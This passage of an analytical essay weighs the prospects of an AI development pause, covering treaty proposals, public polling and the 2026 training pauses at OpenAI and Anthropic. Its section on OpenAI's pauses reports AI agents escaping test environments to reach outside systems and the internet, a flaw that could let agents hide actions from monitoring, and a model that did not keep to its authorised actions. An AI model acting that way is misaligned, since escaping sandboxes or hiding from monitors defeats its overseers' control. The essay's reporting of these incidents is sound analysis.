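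Others have tried to design an agreement that could work without trust. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs and restricting dangerous research, while people kept access to today's safe AI systems. They made verification central because the parties would not trust each other. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July report with a similar recommendation, a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries would move towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

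Proposals like these answer Strand's objection that nobody slows down without believing that the other side will too, because governments that could check each other would need less trust. The proposals do less to answer Wachter, who doubted that governments would cooperate at all.

Governments would also have to agree on when the limits should end, a difficulty the table omits. Finke (2026) compared existing arms-control and environmental treaties in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and found that none set out criteria for ending the treaty altogether. A fixed end date would be easy to verify, but developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the time preparing to race ahead. A test of whether AI had become safe would better fit the purpose of the limits, but governments might disagree about whether developers had passed it.

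Finke recommends a pause of fixed length, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. He suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long and the remaining members would need time to respond if an outsider was catching up. He assumes that governments are willing to negotiate and fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Most of the experts the press consulted doubted that governments were willing to negotiate.

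### Why a round-up cannot measure opinion

Articles like these help explain why people doubt that a slowdown will happen, which matters because different reasons imply different remedies. Better inspection would help with distrust but wouldn't address the doubts of an expert who thinks the companies are insincere.

These quotes cannot show how common the doubts are. Five of the experts quoted (Wachter, Lensen, Strand, Ma and CNA's expert) clearly thought that a slowdown would be very hard to achieve or would not happen. Even if reporters had picked these five at random from an evenly split field, there would be a 1 in 32 chance that all five were doubters.

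Reporters don't pick at random. They need people who reply within a day or two and say something quotable, and some of them had already decided what the article was about. CNA's headline promised to explain "what makes it so difficult", and TechRadar's page title refers to "why experts question the validity" of a slowdown. A reporter with that brief has reason to quote doubters more often. If *d* is the share of doubters in the field, and a reporter is *r* times as likely to quote a doubter as anyone else, the expected share of doubters among those quoted is:

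*rd* / (*rd* + 1 − *d*)

Suppose half the field doubts a slowdown, and a reporter is three times as likely to quote a doubter as a non-doubter. Then 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5), or 75%, of those quoted will be doubters. An unbiased reporter would get the same 75% if three-quarters of the field were doubters, so readers can't tell from the article which is the case.

The choice of experts also leaves gaps. AP introduced none of its five experts as a specialist in arms control or Chinese politics, although both bear directly on whether the two governments could reach an agreement. None of the five came from the groups that have drafted treaties to halt AI. The Atlantic Council consulted its own staff, who know international affairs but may share assumptions.

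Counting articles makes the agreement look wider than it is. *The Times of Israel* ran the AP article and Geo News ran AFP's, so a reader who saw the same doubts on several sites may have been reading one agency's reporting. Tabassi appears both in AP's article and in Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), a discussion with her colleagues Kyle Chan and Thomas Wright.

The experts were also reacting to the same few days of news. Strand said he had leaned towards thinking the calls for a slowdown were purely for show until that weekend, when he read the latest news about the two governments and decided it almost didn't matter whether they were. Some of the answers might have been different if the reporters had called two weeks later, after the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

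## What the public wants and what it expects

Most polls about AI ask people what they want rather than what they think will happen. A survey of 2,000 US adults in the autumn of 2025 asked both. Almost two-thirds supported an immediate pause, but three-quarters thought AI as capable as human experts was coming anyway.

### One survey, two kinds of question

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents the results of this survey. The firm conducted it from 29 September to 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter.

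Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" means autonomous systems that can pursue complex goals and match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running a scientific research project from start to finish without human guidance. "Superhuman AI" would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks" and could improve itself and design better AI systems.

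| | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Want nobody to build it, or not until it is proven safe | 57% | 64% |
| Think somebody will develop it | 75% | 67% |
| Think something will prevent it | 15% | 23% |
| Not sure what will happen | 10% | 11% |

In a separate question, 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. Respondents rated each approach separately, and the two figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% must have supported both, though both can't happen at once. Some may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, but others were probably endorsing any option that sounded careful. The 64% figure therefore probably overstates how many people would choose a halt over strict rules.

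The expectation figures also don't directly measure how many people expect a pause. The answer "prevented" covered technological obstacles as well as government action, so someone who thought the technology would reach its limits would choose it without expecting a pause. Someone who expected governments to halt development in 2027 and allow it again in 2032 would instead say that expert-level AI will be developed.

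Still, many people did not expect a pause. About half of respondents thought companies would develop expert-level AI quickly and with minimal safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with a long pause beforehand. Another quarter expected development on other terms, and some of them may have had a temporary pause in mind. If all of them did, and everyone who answered "prevented" was thinking of government action, about 40% of respondents would have expected a pause of any kind, but the true share is probably much lower.

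Another answer suggests that some respondents had not settled on a view. Although 23% thought something would prevent superhuman AI, very few people chose "never" when Bryson Gillette asked when each kind of AI would arrive. Some of the 23% may have meant that something would delay superhuman AI.

The survey's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, has a clear position. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), calls the results "a clear mandate for policymakers". The survey did ask respondents to rate both benefits, such as curing diseases, and risks, such as mass unemployment. But "until safety is proven" is a flattering way to describe a pause, since anyone who opposes it seems to favour unsafe AI.

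The sponsor had less obvious reason to want a high figure for expected development, although the finding that people expect minimal safeguards helps its case for regulation. The descriptions may still have raised the figure for expected development by telling respondents that several large companies were already working on expert-level AI, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks.

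### The people who know most about AI

Bryson Gillette also tested respondents on 16 questions about what AI can do. People with high scores were the most likely to want restrictions on expert-level AI and the least likely to think anything would prevent it.

| Quiz score | Share of adults | Want nobody to build it, or not until it is proven safe | Think something will prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
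| High (12–16 correct) | 24% | 71% | 8% |
| Moderate (8–11) | 61% | 58% | 16% |
| Low (0–7) | 15% | 45% | 26% |

The low group had about 300 people and the high group about 480, so sampling error could shift their expectation figures by roughly five and two percentage points, respectively. That is far too little to explain the gap between 8% and 26%.

One explanation is that people who follow AI have seen how quickly it is advancing and how little has slowed it. But the quiz may have produced part of the pattern. Some questions tested whether respondents knew that AI can already deceive people or act to avoid being shut down. Anyone inclined to believe AI is very capable would get these right, and would also find expert-level AI easier to imagine. Age may also matter. Low scorers were more often young, and 20% of adults under 55 expected prevention, compared with 9% of older adults.

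Self-rated knowledge shows the opposite pattern. Among people who called their knowledge advanced or expert, 25% thought something would prevent expert-level AI and 36% thought something would prevent superhuman AI, both well above average. These people might know something about regulation or technical obstacles that others don't, but the quiz suggests that some overrated themselves. As many as 28% of low scorers called themselves advanced or expert or weren't sure how much they knew, compared with at most 20% of high scorers. Bryson Gillette also found that people who claimed a lot of experience with AI tended to hold views similar to those of low scorers.

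The quiz is probably the better guide, since it tested people's knowledge instead of their confidence. However, the high scorers' expectations aren't necessarily more accurate, because someone can know what a chatbot can do without knowing what governments will do.

In the survey of AI researchers that Tech Brew summarised, those who believed AGI was inevitable were more likely to support fast development. In the public survey, the groups most convinced that expert-level AI was coming were the most opposed to building it under current conditions. The public result counts against the idea that people come to accept AI when they see no way of stopping it, though it is a comparison of groups and might not hold for individuals.

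### "Too fast" before and after the summer of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in and the company leaders' calls for a slowdown came almost a year after that survey. They seem to have had little effect on the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast, which was already close to two-thirds.

Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of adults polled by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research thought AI was developing too fast in the United States. The centre interviewed 2,140 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling between 24 and 28 September 2026. Earlier in the year, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist* had found almost the same share.

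| Poll | When | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | May–June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The three pollsters asked different questions, so the table could hide a small change. In Pew's poll 16% of people weren't sure, whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three answers. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a lower figure from a separate poll, in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast.

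People who think AI is developing too fast may want anything from slightly stricter testing to the closure of every frontier lab, so they don't necessarily support a pause. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say AI is developing too fast (76% versus 54%).

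CBS News and YouGov offered a choice more relevant to a pause when they polled 2,051 American adults between 16 and 18 September, days after Amodei's essay. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people wanted to slow AI development, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most thought the United States needed to develop AI to be competitive, and to do so faster than China. The report's text gives no percentages, so "most" could mean anything from a bare majority to nearly everyone.

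In the Politico poll, conducted the same week, about half of adults in six countries preferred a pause. The polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each country. Those who chose a pause agreed that AI was already advanced enough. The Ukrainian article *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 31% and 40% preferred to keep building more powerful models for their potential benefits.

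The United States was one of the six countries, so the two polls seem to disagree about how many Americans want development to stop. The wording probably explains most of the difference. "Stopped completely" sounds permanent and might include the AI tools people already use, whereas Politico's question concerned more powerful models. The answer options matter too. Someone who wants AI to slow down can say so in a poll that offers "slow down", but may well choose a pause if the only alternative is to continue.

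All six countries are Western democracies, and none of these polls shows what people in China want.

### Wanting a slowdown and a lead

People can without contradiction want AI development to slow down and want the United States to develop it faster than China, because the United States could slow down and stay ahead if China slowed down too.

Suppose American labs are 6 points ahead on some scale of capability and improve by 10 points a year, while Chinese labs improve by 8 (the numbers are invented). After two years, the American lead is:

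- 6 + 2 × (10 − 8) = 10 points if neither country slows down
- 6 + 2 × (5 − 4) = 8 points if both halve their speed
- 6 + 2 × (5 − 8) = 0 points if only the United States does

Someone who wants both a slowdown and a lead can have both in the second case but not in the third. So whether the two wishes conflict depends on what China does. Polls of the public usually don't specify this, unlike the AI Impacts question about speed.

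The two wishes may also come partly from different people. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and slightly under half considered competition with China highly important. If the second figure was 47%, anywhere from 11% to 47% of respondents could have held both views. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to stress competition and less likely to think AI was moving too fast, which suggests the overlap was well below the maximum.

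In Politico's poll, 44% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 supported a pause and 40% supported continuing development. Almost half of these voters also thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. Some of them may want a pause only if other countries join.

A 2018 American survey found that people could support competition and cooperation at once. It asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a correlation of −0.05 between the answers, so one answer barely predicted the other. Respondents who had first read about the danger of an arms race were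 more likely to treat the two policies as alternatives.

When pollsters make people choose between caution and speed in AI development, most usually choose caution. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Those who chose caution may have assumed that the United States could be careful and still lead. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research made the tradeoff explicit, and a majority of voters still preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead as a result (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2026).

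A US lead in AI may matter less to the public than politicians assume. In June 2026, 43% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, while 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Support for working with other countries is also limited. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) covered a Fox News poll from May in which 51% wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries and 49% wanted it to act alone.

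### What wording and sponsors can do

In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans about a pause in AI development, using three versions of the question. One version said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months over fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether people would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Across the three versions, support ranged from 58% to 61% and opposition from 19% to 23%.

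The research organisation Rethink Priorities suspected that the wording encouraged people to agree. Later that month it asked 2,444 US adults a similar question, but said only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and briefly gave the opposing view of other technology leaders. It found that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know (Rethink Priorities, 2023).

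Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the lower support. The counterargument alone probably doesn't explain it, because one of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition and still received 60% support. The number of signatories may have affected the results, and so may the samples, since the two organisations recruited respondents differently. To isolate the effect of the wording, a pollster would need to assign both versions at random within one sample.

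More Americans supported a six-month pause than opposed it, whichever version of the question they saw. The 51% from 2023 and the Future of Life Institute's 64% from 2025 can't be read as growing support, because the 2023 question was about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI and the 2025 question was about a pause until safety is proven.

The wording of other questions favours caution more strongly. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, people chose whether companies should get AI right, even if that meant slower progress, or rush ahead and risk mistakes. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77% chose getting it right. The remaining 23% is surprisingly high, since the question described the alternative as rushing.

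Poll sponsors with a position to promote can choose questions that favour it. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, asked how concerning it was that adversaries like China "could be winning the race on artificial intelligence", and 33% of respondents were very concerned and 36% somewhat concerned (TechNet, 2025). The question presupposes a race and does not measure whether people want to end it. America's New Majority Project, which publishes its polls with advice on how to use them, notes that the threat of Chinese leadership in AI can reduce support for restrictions, but it also found that only a minority favoured rapid development.

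In a 2023 poll sponsored by the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that argues for a more cautious approach, 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. YouGov, an established firm, collected the answers, but that doesn't guarantee the questions were neutral. A second poll sponsored by the institute that year, covered in Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*, found that 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence.

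A year later, the institute's director, Daniel Colson, concluded from its polling that the public did not see stopping AI development as an option, even though he advocates caution himself. He said in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* that people overwhelmingly wanted a "third path", development with guardrails, when his pollsters offered one. But middle options tend to attract people who haven't thought much about a subject, so the third path's popularity may partly reflect how the institute set out the choices.

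Sponsored polls exaggerate how much the public agrees with their sponsors, but independent pollsters also find that far more Americans think AI is moving too fast than too slowly. The general preference for caution is therefore well established, but the percentage who want a pause is much less certain because it changes with the length of the pause, the reasons given for it and the alternatives offered.

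### Polls of readers

A reader poll can be even more misleading, because it includes only people who see it and choose to answer. In September 2025, Afifi-Sabet's *Do you think we should stop the progress of AI*, on the science news site Live Science, invited readers to vote on whether to stop AI before it becomes powerful enough to "snuff us out at the snap of its fingers". People worried about AI were more likely to click on the article than people with no strong feelings about AI.

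Of the 1,787 Live Science readers who had voted when the site reported the results, 46% wanted to stop AI development immediately and 30% wanted to delay it until there were proper safeguards. 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, and 5% thought AI would never reach the point in question. The voters were not a random sample, so even with this many votes, the figures can't be assumed to represent the public or even Live Science's readers.

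Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reported in its headline that readers believed it was too late to stop AI. The claim came from the comments under the poll, where most commenters seemed to think that AI had already gone too far. In the vote itself, 30% wanted a delay, and the four published answers together account for 90% of the votes. Even if everyone in the remaining 10% thought it was too late, they would have been a small minority.

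### The question pollsters have not asked

No recent poll in any country appears to have asked the public whether a global pause or an AI treaty will happen. The closest question, from the 2018 American survey, was how likely it was that the United States and China "can cooperate" on each of five problems in governing AI, of which each respondent considered three. The average answer ranged from 40% for preventing surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties to 48% for making AI systems act in line with human values.

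These averages are higher than most of the treaty forecasts on Metaculus, but the question was much easier to answer optimistically. It set no deadline and didn't define cooperation, so a joint research project might have been enough. It also asked whether countries "can" cooperate, and people may think cooperation is possible without expecting it. The survey took place before ChatGPT, the export controls on advanced chips and the incidents of 2026, so it is weak evidence of what Americans expect now.

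In May 2026, CBS News (2026) and YouGov found that two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI. They presumably don't expect their government to negotiate a worldwide halt either, though some may have been thinking of everyday uses, such as deepfakes or homework, and a government that fails to regulate those could still sign a treaty on frontier models.

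Asking the public directly could produce unreliable answers. Rethink Priorities warned that AI is complicated and new to most respondents, so polls risk collecting "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot. The risk would be greater for a question about a treaty that few of them have considered. The Forecasting Research Institute is well placed to ask, since members of the public already answer its questions alongside experts and superforecasters.

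Two people interviewed for the article on the AP-NORC poll expected AI to keep advancing. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job, said that he could do nothing to control AI and that "it's going to evolve". Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, said the speed of its progress didn't really bother her.

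## Company pauses in 2026 and the pressure of competition

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their most advanced work for safety reasons, which shows that competition doesn't rule out a pause. But these pauses lasted days or weeks and covered only part of each company's work, and no company is known to have stopped because a rival had. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that companies would accept a long or joint halt. Skeptics often argue that a company that stops alone loses customers, investors and staff to its rivals, so none will stop for long.

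### What a company stands to lose

*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, discusses OpenAI's first pause alongside its finances. OpenAI's revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion, and some OpenAI shareholders were disappointed that OpenAI wasn't catching up. With losses that large, OpenAI depends on investors who expect it to grow.

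Both companies were also planning to sell shares to the public. Anthropic went ahead on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest listing in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Two months earlier, Karpf (2026) had complained in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about AI's dangers but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". AP reports that OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Its growing losses may have given it other reasons to wait.

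Spending on data centres gives companies more to lose from a pause. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77% more than the year before. A pause in training wouldn't leave data centres idle, because they can also run existing models for customers. OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. But a long pause would weaken the case for building more data centres, since much of their expected value depends on better models.

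Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks commercial pressure also affects safety checks. She told Axios that companies have "extremely strong commercial incentives to launch fast", so any test required before a release is likely to be rushed (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026). She suggested assessing each company's most capable models every quarter instead, whether or not a release was due.

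### Anthropic's conditions for stopping

A change in Anthropic's policy is the most direct evidence that competition discourages pauses. In February 2026, the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading American companies are usually close in capability, so this exception could apply most of the time.

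In an essay that June, discussed in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing. It also argued that everyone could end up less safe if a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up. This safety argument and commercial self-interest both favor not pausing alone, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the company's decision.

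In the June essay, Anthropic also said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse. That describes the incentive fairly, but Anthropic later delayed a training run without requiring anything from its rivals.

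### OpenAI's two pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn came after its AI agents got past the limits of their test or training environments and reached outside systems.

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped using its frontier models in research wherever they could run code or reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold then, and the company restarted it on 28 August, according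 to its later post *Path to Astra*.

Much of OpenAI's other work continued, and the company wrote in September that the pause "did not halt all research". It ran smaller training runs and evaluations to study how its models behaved, and prioritized safety research when moving work to more secure systems. 刘 reports that Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect only more distant releases. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, about two weeks after announcing the pause.

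OpenAI's pause was short, but the monitoring it added continues to slow its work slightly. Automated systems now watch its more capable models during training and testing whenever the models use tools. The company estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being watched. If the system raises an alarm about a serious breach and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

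The September pause was broader but shorter. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

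*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, states that OpenAI gave its account of the resumption on 23 October, three weeks after training restarted. A day earlier, the testing organisations METR and Redwood Research had disclosed weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its safeguards in use, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. OpenAI itself decided when its systems were safe enough to resume training.

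OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is arguably better evidence against the commercial argument than the training pauses, because a company that withholds a nearly finished product gives up sales it could have made within weeks. But it is not evidence of a halt in development, since a company can keep training a model it doesn't release.

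### Anthropic's pause and its later delay

On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings where a model practises tasks, so the company could pause the risky ones and continue training in others. It released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

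In the autumn, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which the model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI paused in response to breaches, so Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a company can stop as a precaution.

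Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was transferring more than 100 others during the delay, including some senior team leaders. The company also reported fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that existing products were unaffected. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said it would make up for some of the lost time. He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if its security wasn't good enough by January.

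Tech Trenches doubts how much this delay means. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The company had also included the delay among the risks to investors in its share sale prospectus on 26 October, and presented it as safety leadership only after the listing. Tech Trenches still accepts that the company did delay something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties.

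The table compares the training pauses. In each case, the company itself decided when to stop and when it could resume.

| Company | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, evaluations and preparations for Astra | Two weeks, longer for the largest planned run |
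| Anthropic, announced in August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Product releases | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Existing products | 11 days |
| Anthropic, announced in the autumn | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research and existing products | At least six weeks |

Anthropic held back Mythos, a finished model, from February to June, longer than any of these pauses. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result (quoted in Tech Trenches).

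### What rivals did in the meantime

OpenAI's September pause is the best test of whether rivals stop when a leading company does, because it was public and covered the most advanced work. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the pause began, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before it ended. Both companies had finished the main training of these models earlier, so the releases don't prove that either was training new models during the pause. But neither company is known to have paused in response to OpenAI.

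Earlier that month, Altman had told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to Siddiqui. Nine days after Siddiqui's report, OpenAI paused alone. It later said that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had paused without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic's pretraining delay began about a month after OpenAI resumed. The pauses the two companies reported in August may have overlapped, but there is no sign that the companies agreed on them.

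Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security. On this view, companies can judge for themselves when to wait. That is consistent with what happened in 2026, but it gives no reason to expect an industry-wide pause.

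The likely cost of a pause depends on how long it lasts compared with the company's lead. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is *L* days ahead, pauses for *T* days, and keeps up a share *s* of its normal progress while its rivals continue at full speed, its remaining lead is:

*L* − *T* × (1 − *s*)

If a company with a 90-day lead makes no progress during a pause, an 11-day pause uses up 12% of the lead and a six-week pause uses up 47%. A six-month pause, the length that the 2023 open letter proposed, would leave it about three months behind. If smaller-scale research kept up a third of its normal progress, the six-week pause would use up 28 days of the lead instead of 42. The pauses of 2026 were therefore short enough for a leading company to stay ahead, and companies could still do the kinds of work that reduce the loss, so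 these pauses aren't evidence that a company would accept falling behind.

A joint pause would remove this disadvantage, but companies would need a shared way to decide when it applied. In late November, OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds that companies could cross only after showing they had adequate safeguards. It suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had published scores for its own models, but outsiders couldn't check them.

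### Whether customers, investors and staff left

None of the published accounts shows customers leaving OpenAI or Anthropic because of a pause, which is unsurprising because both companies kept selling their finished models. OpenAI's problem in September was that demand exceeded its computing power. A pause would test customer loyalty more if it lasted long enough for a company's best model to fall clearly behind a rival's.

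Investors reacted calmly to the only pause by a listed company. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, and Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost. However, an index provider was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Investors had also known about the delay since October, so the price may already have reflected it.

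Pressure from staff may even favour pauses. OpenAI's September discussion of a slowdown followed resignations and public warnings from former researchers, and more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs had already asked for the means to slow down. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says other companies become much more interested in a practice after a few candidates give it as their reason. Amodei has an interest in believing this, but it would help explain why Altman so quickly matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators.

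thezvi wrote in December that the labs had done well to let evaluators in but had not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly because the labs want to protect their intellectual property. If so, competition weakened the arrangement meant to let outsiders verify a slowdown.

Without such checks, a pause is also hard to interpret. 刘 reports that some people online suspected OpenAI's August pause was marketing, or worried that labs would cite safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but a rival deciding whether to pause too would face the same uncertainty.

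### Antitrust law and a joint pause

The law allows a company to pause on its own, so antitrust law isn't the reason the pauses of 2026 were short. It becomes an obstacle when companies want to agree to pause together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever their justification.

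Felstead argues that a joint pause risks falling into the second group, because it is in form an agreement among competitors to limit output. He illustrates this with a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other labs then stop work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves:

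- If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement.
- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still restricts another lab's output.
- If the labs sign a formal agreement with each other, a court might find it illegal per se.

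A pause works better with firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating, but these same features would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

A court might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, since most of the people harmed would not be parties to any transaction. But a company would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

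Several current and former officials say companies don't need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who used to head the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said the law doesn't prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any lab with a concern. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google.

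These assurances cover less than a pause would require. Lehane was referring to conversations, and Woodward to a 2014 policy statement on sharing information about cyber threats. As Mondaq points out, that statement doesn't necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases. A law that protects some joint research also offers only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Labs can probably warn each other about a dangerous capability without much legal risk, but promising each other to stop training is riskier.

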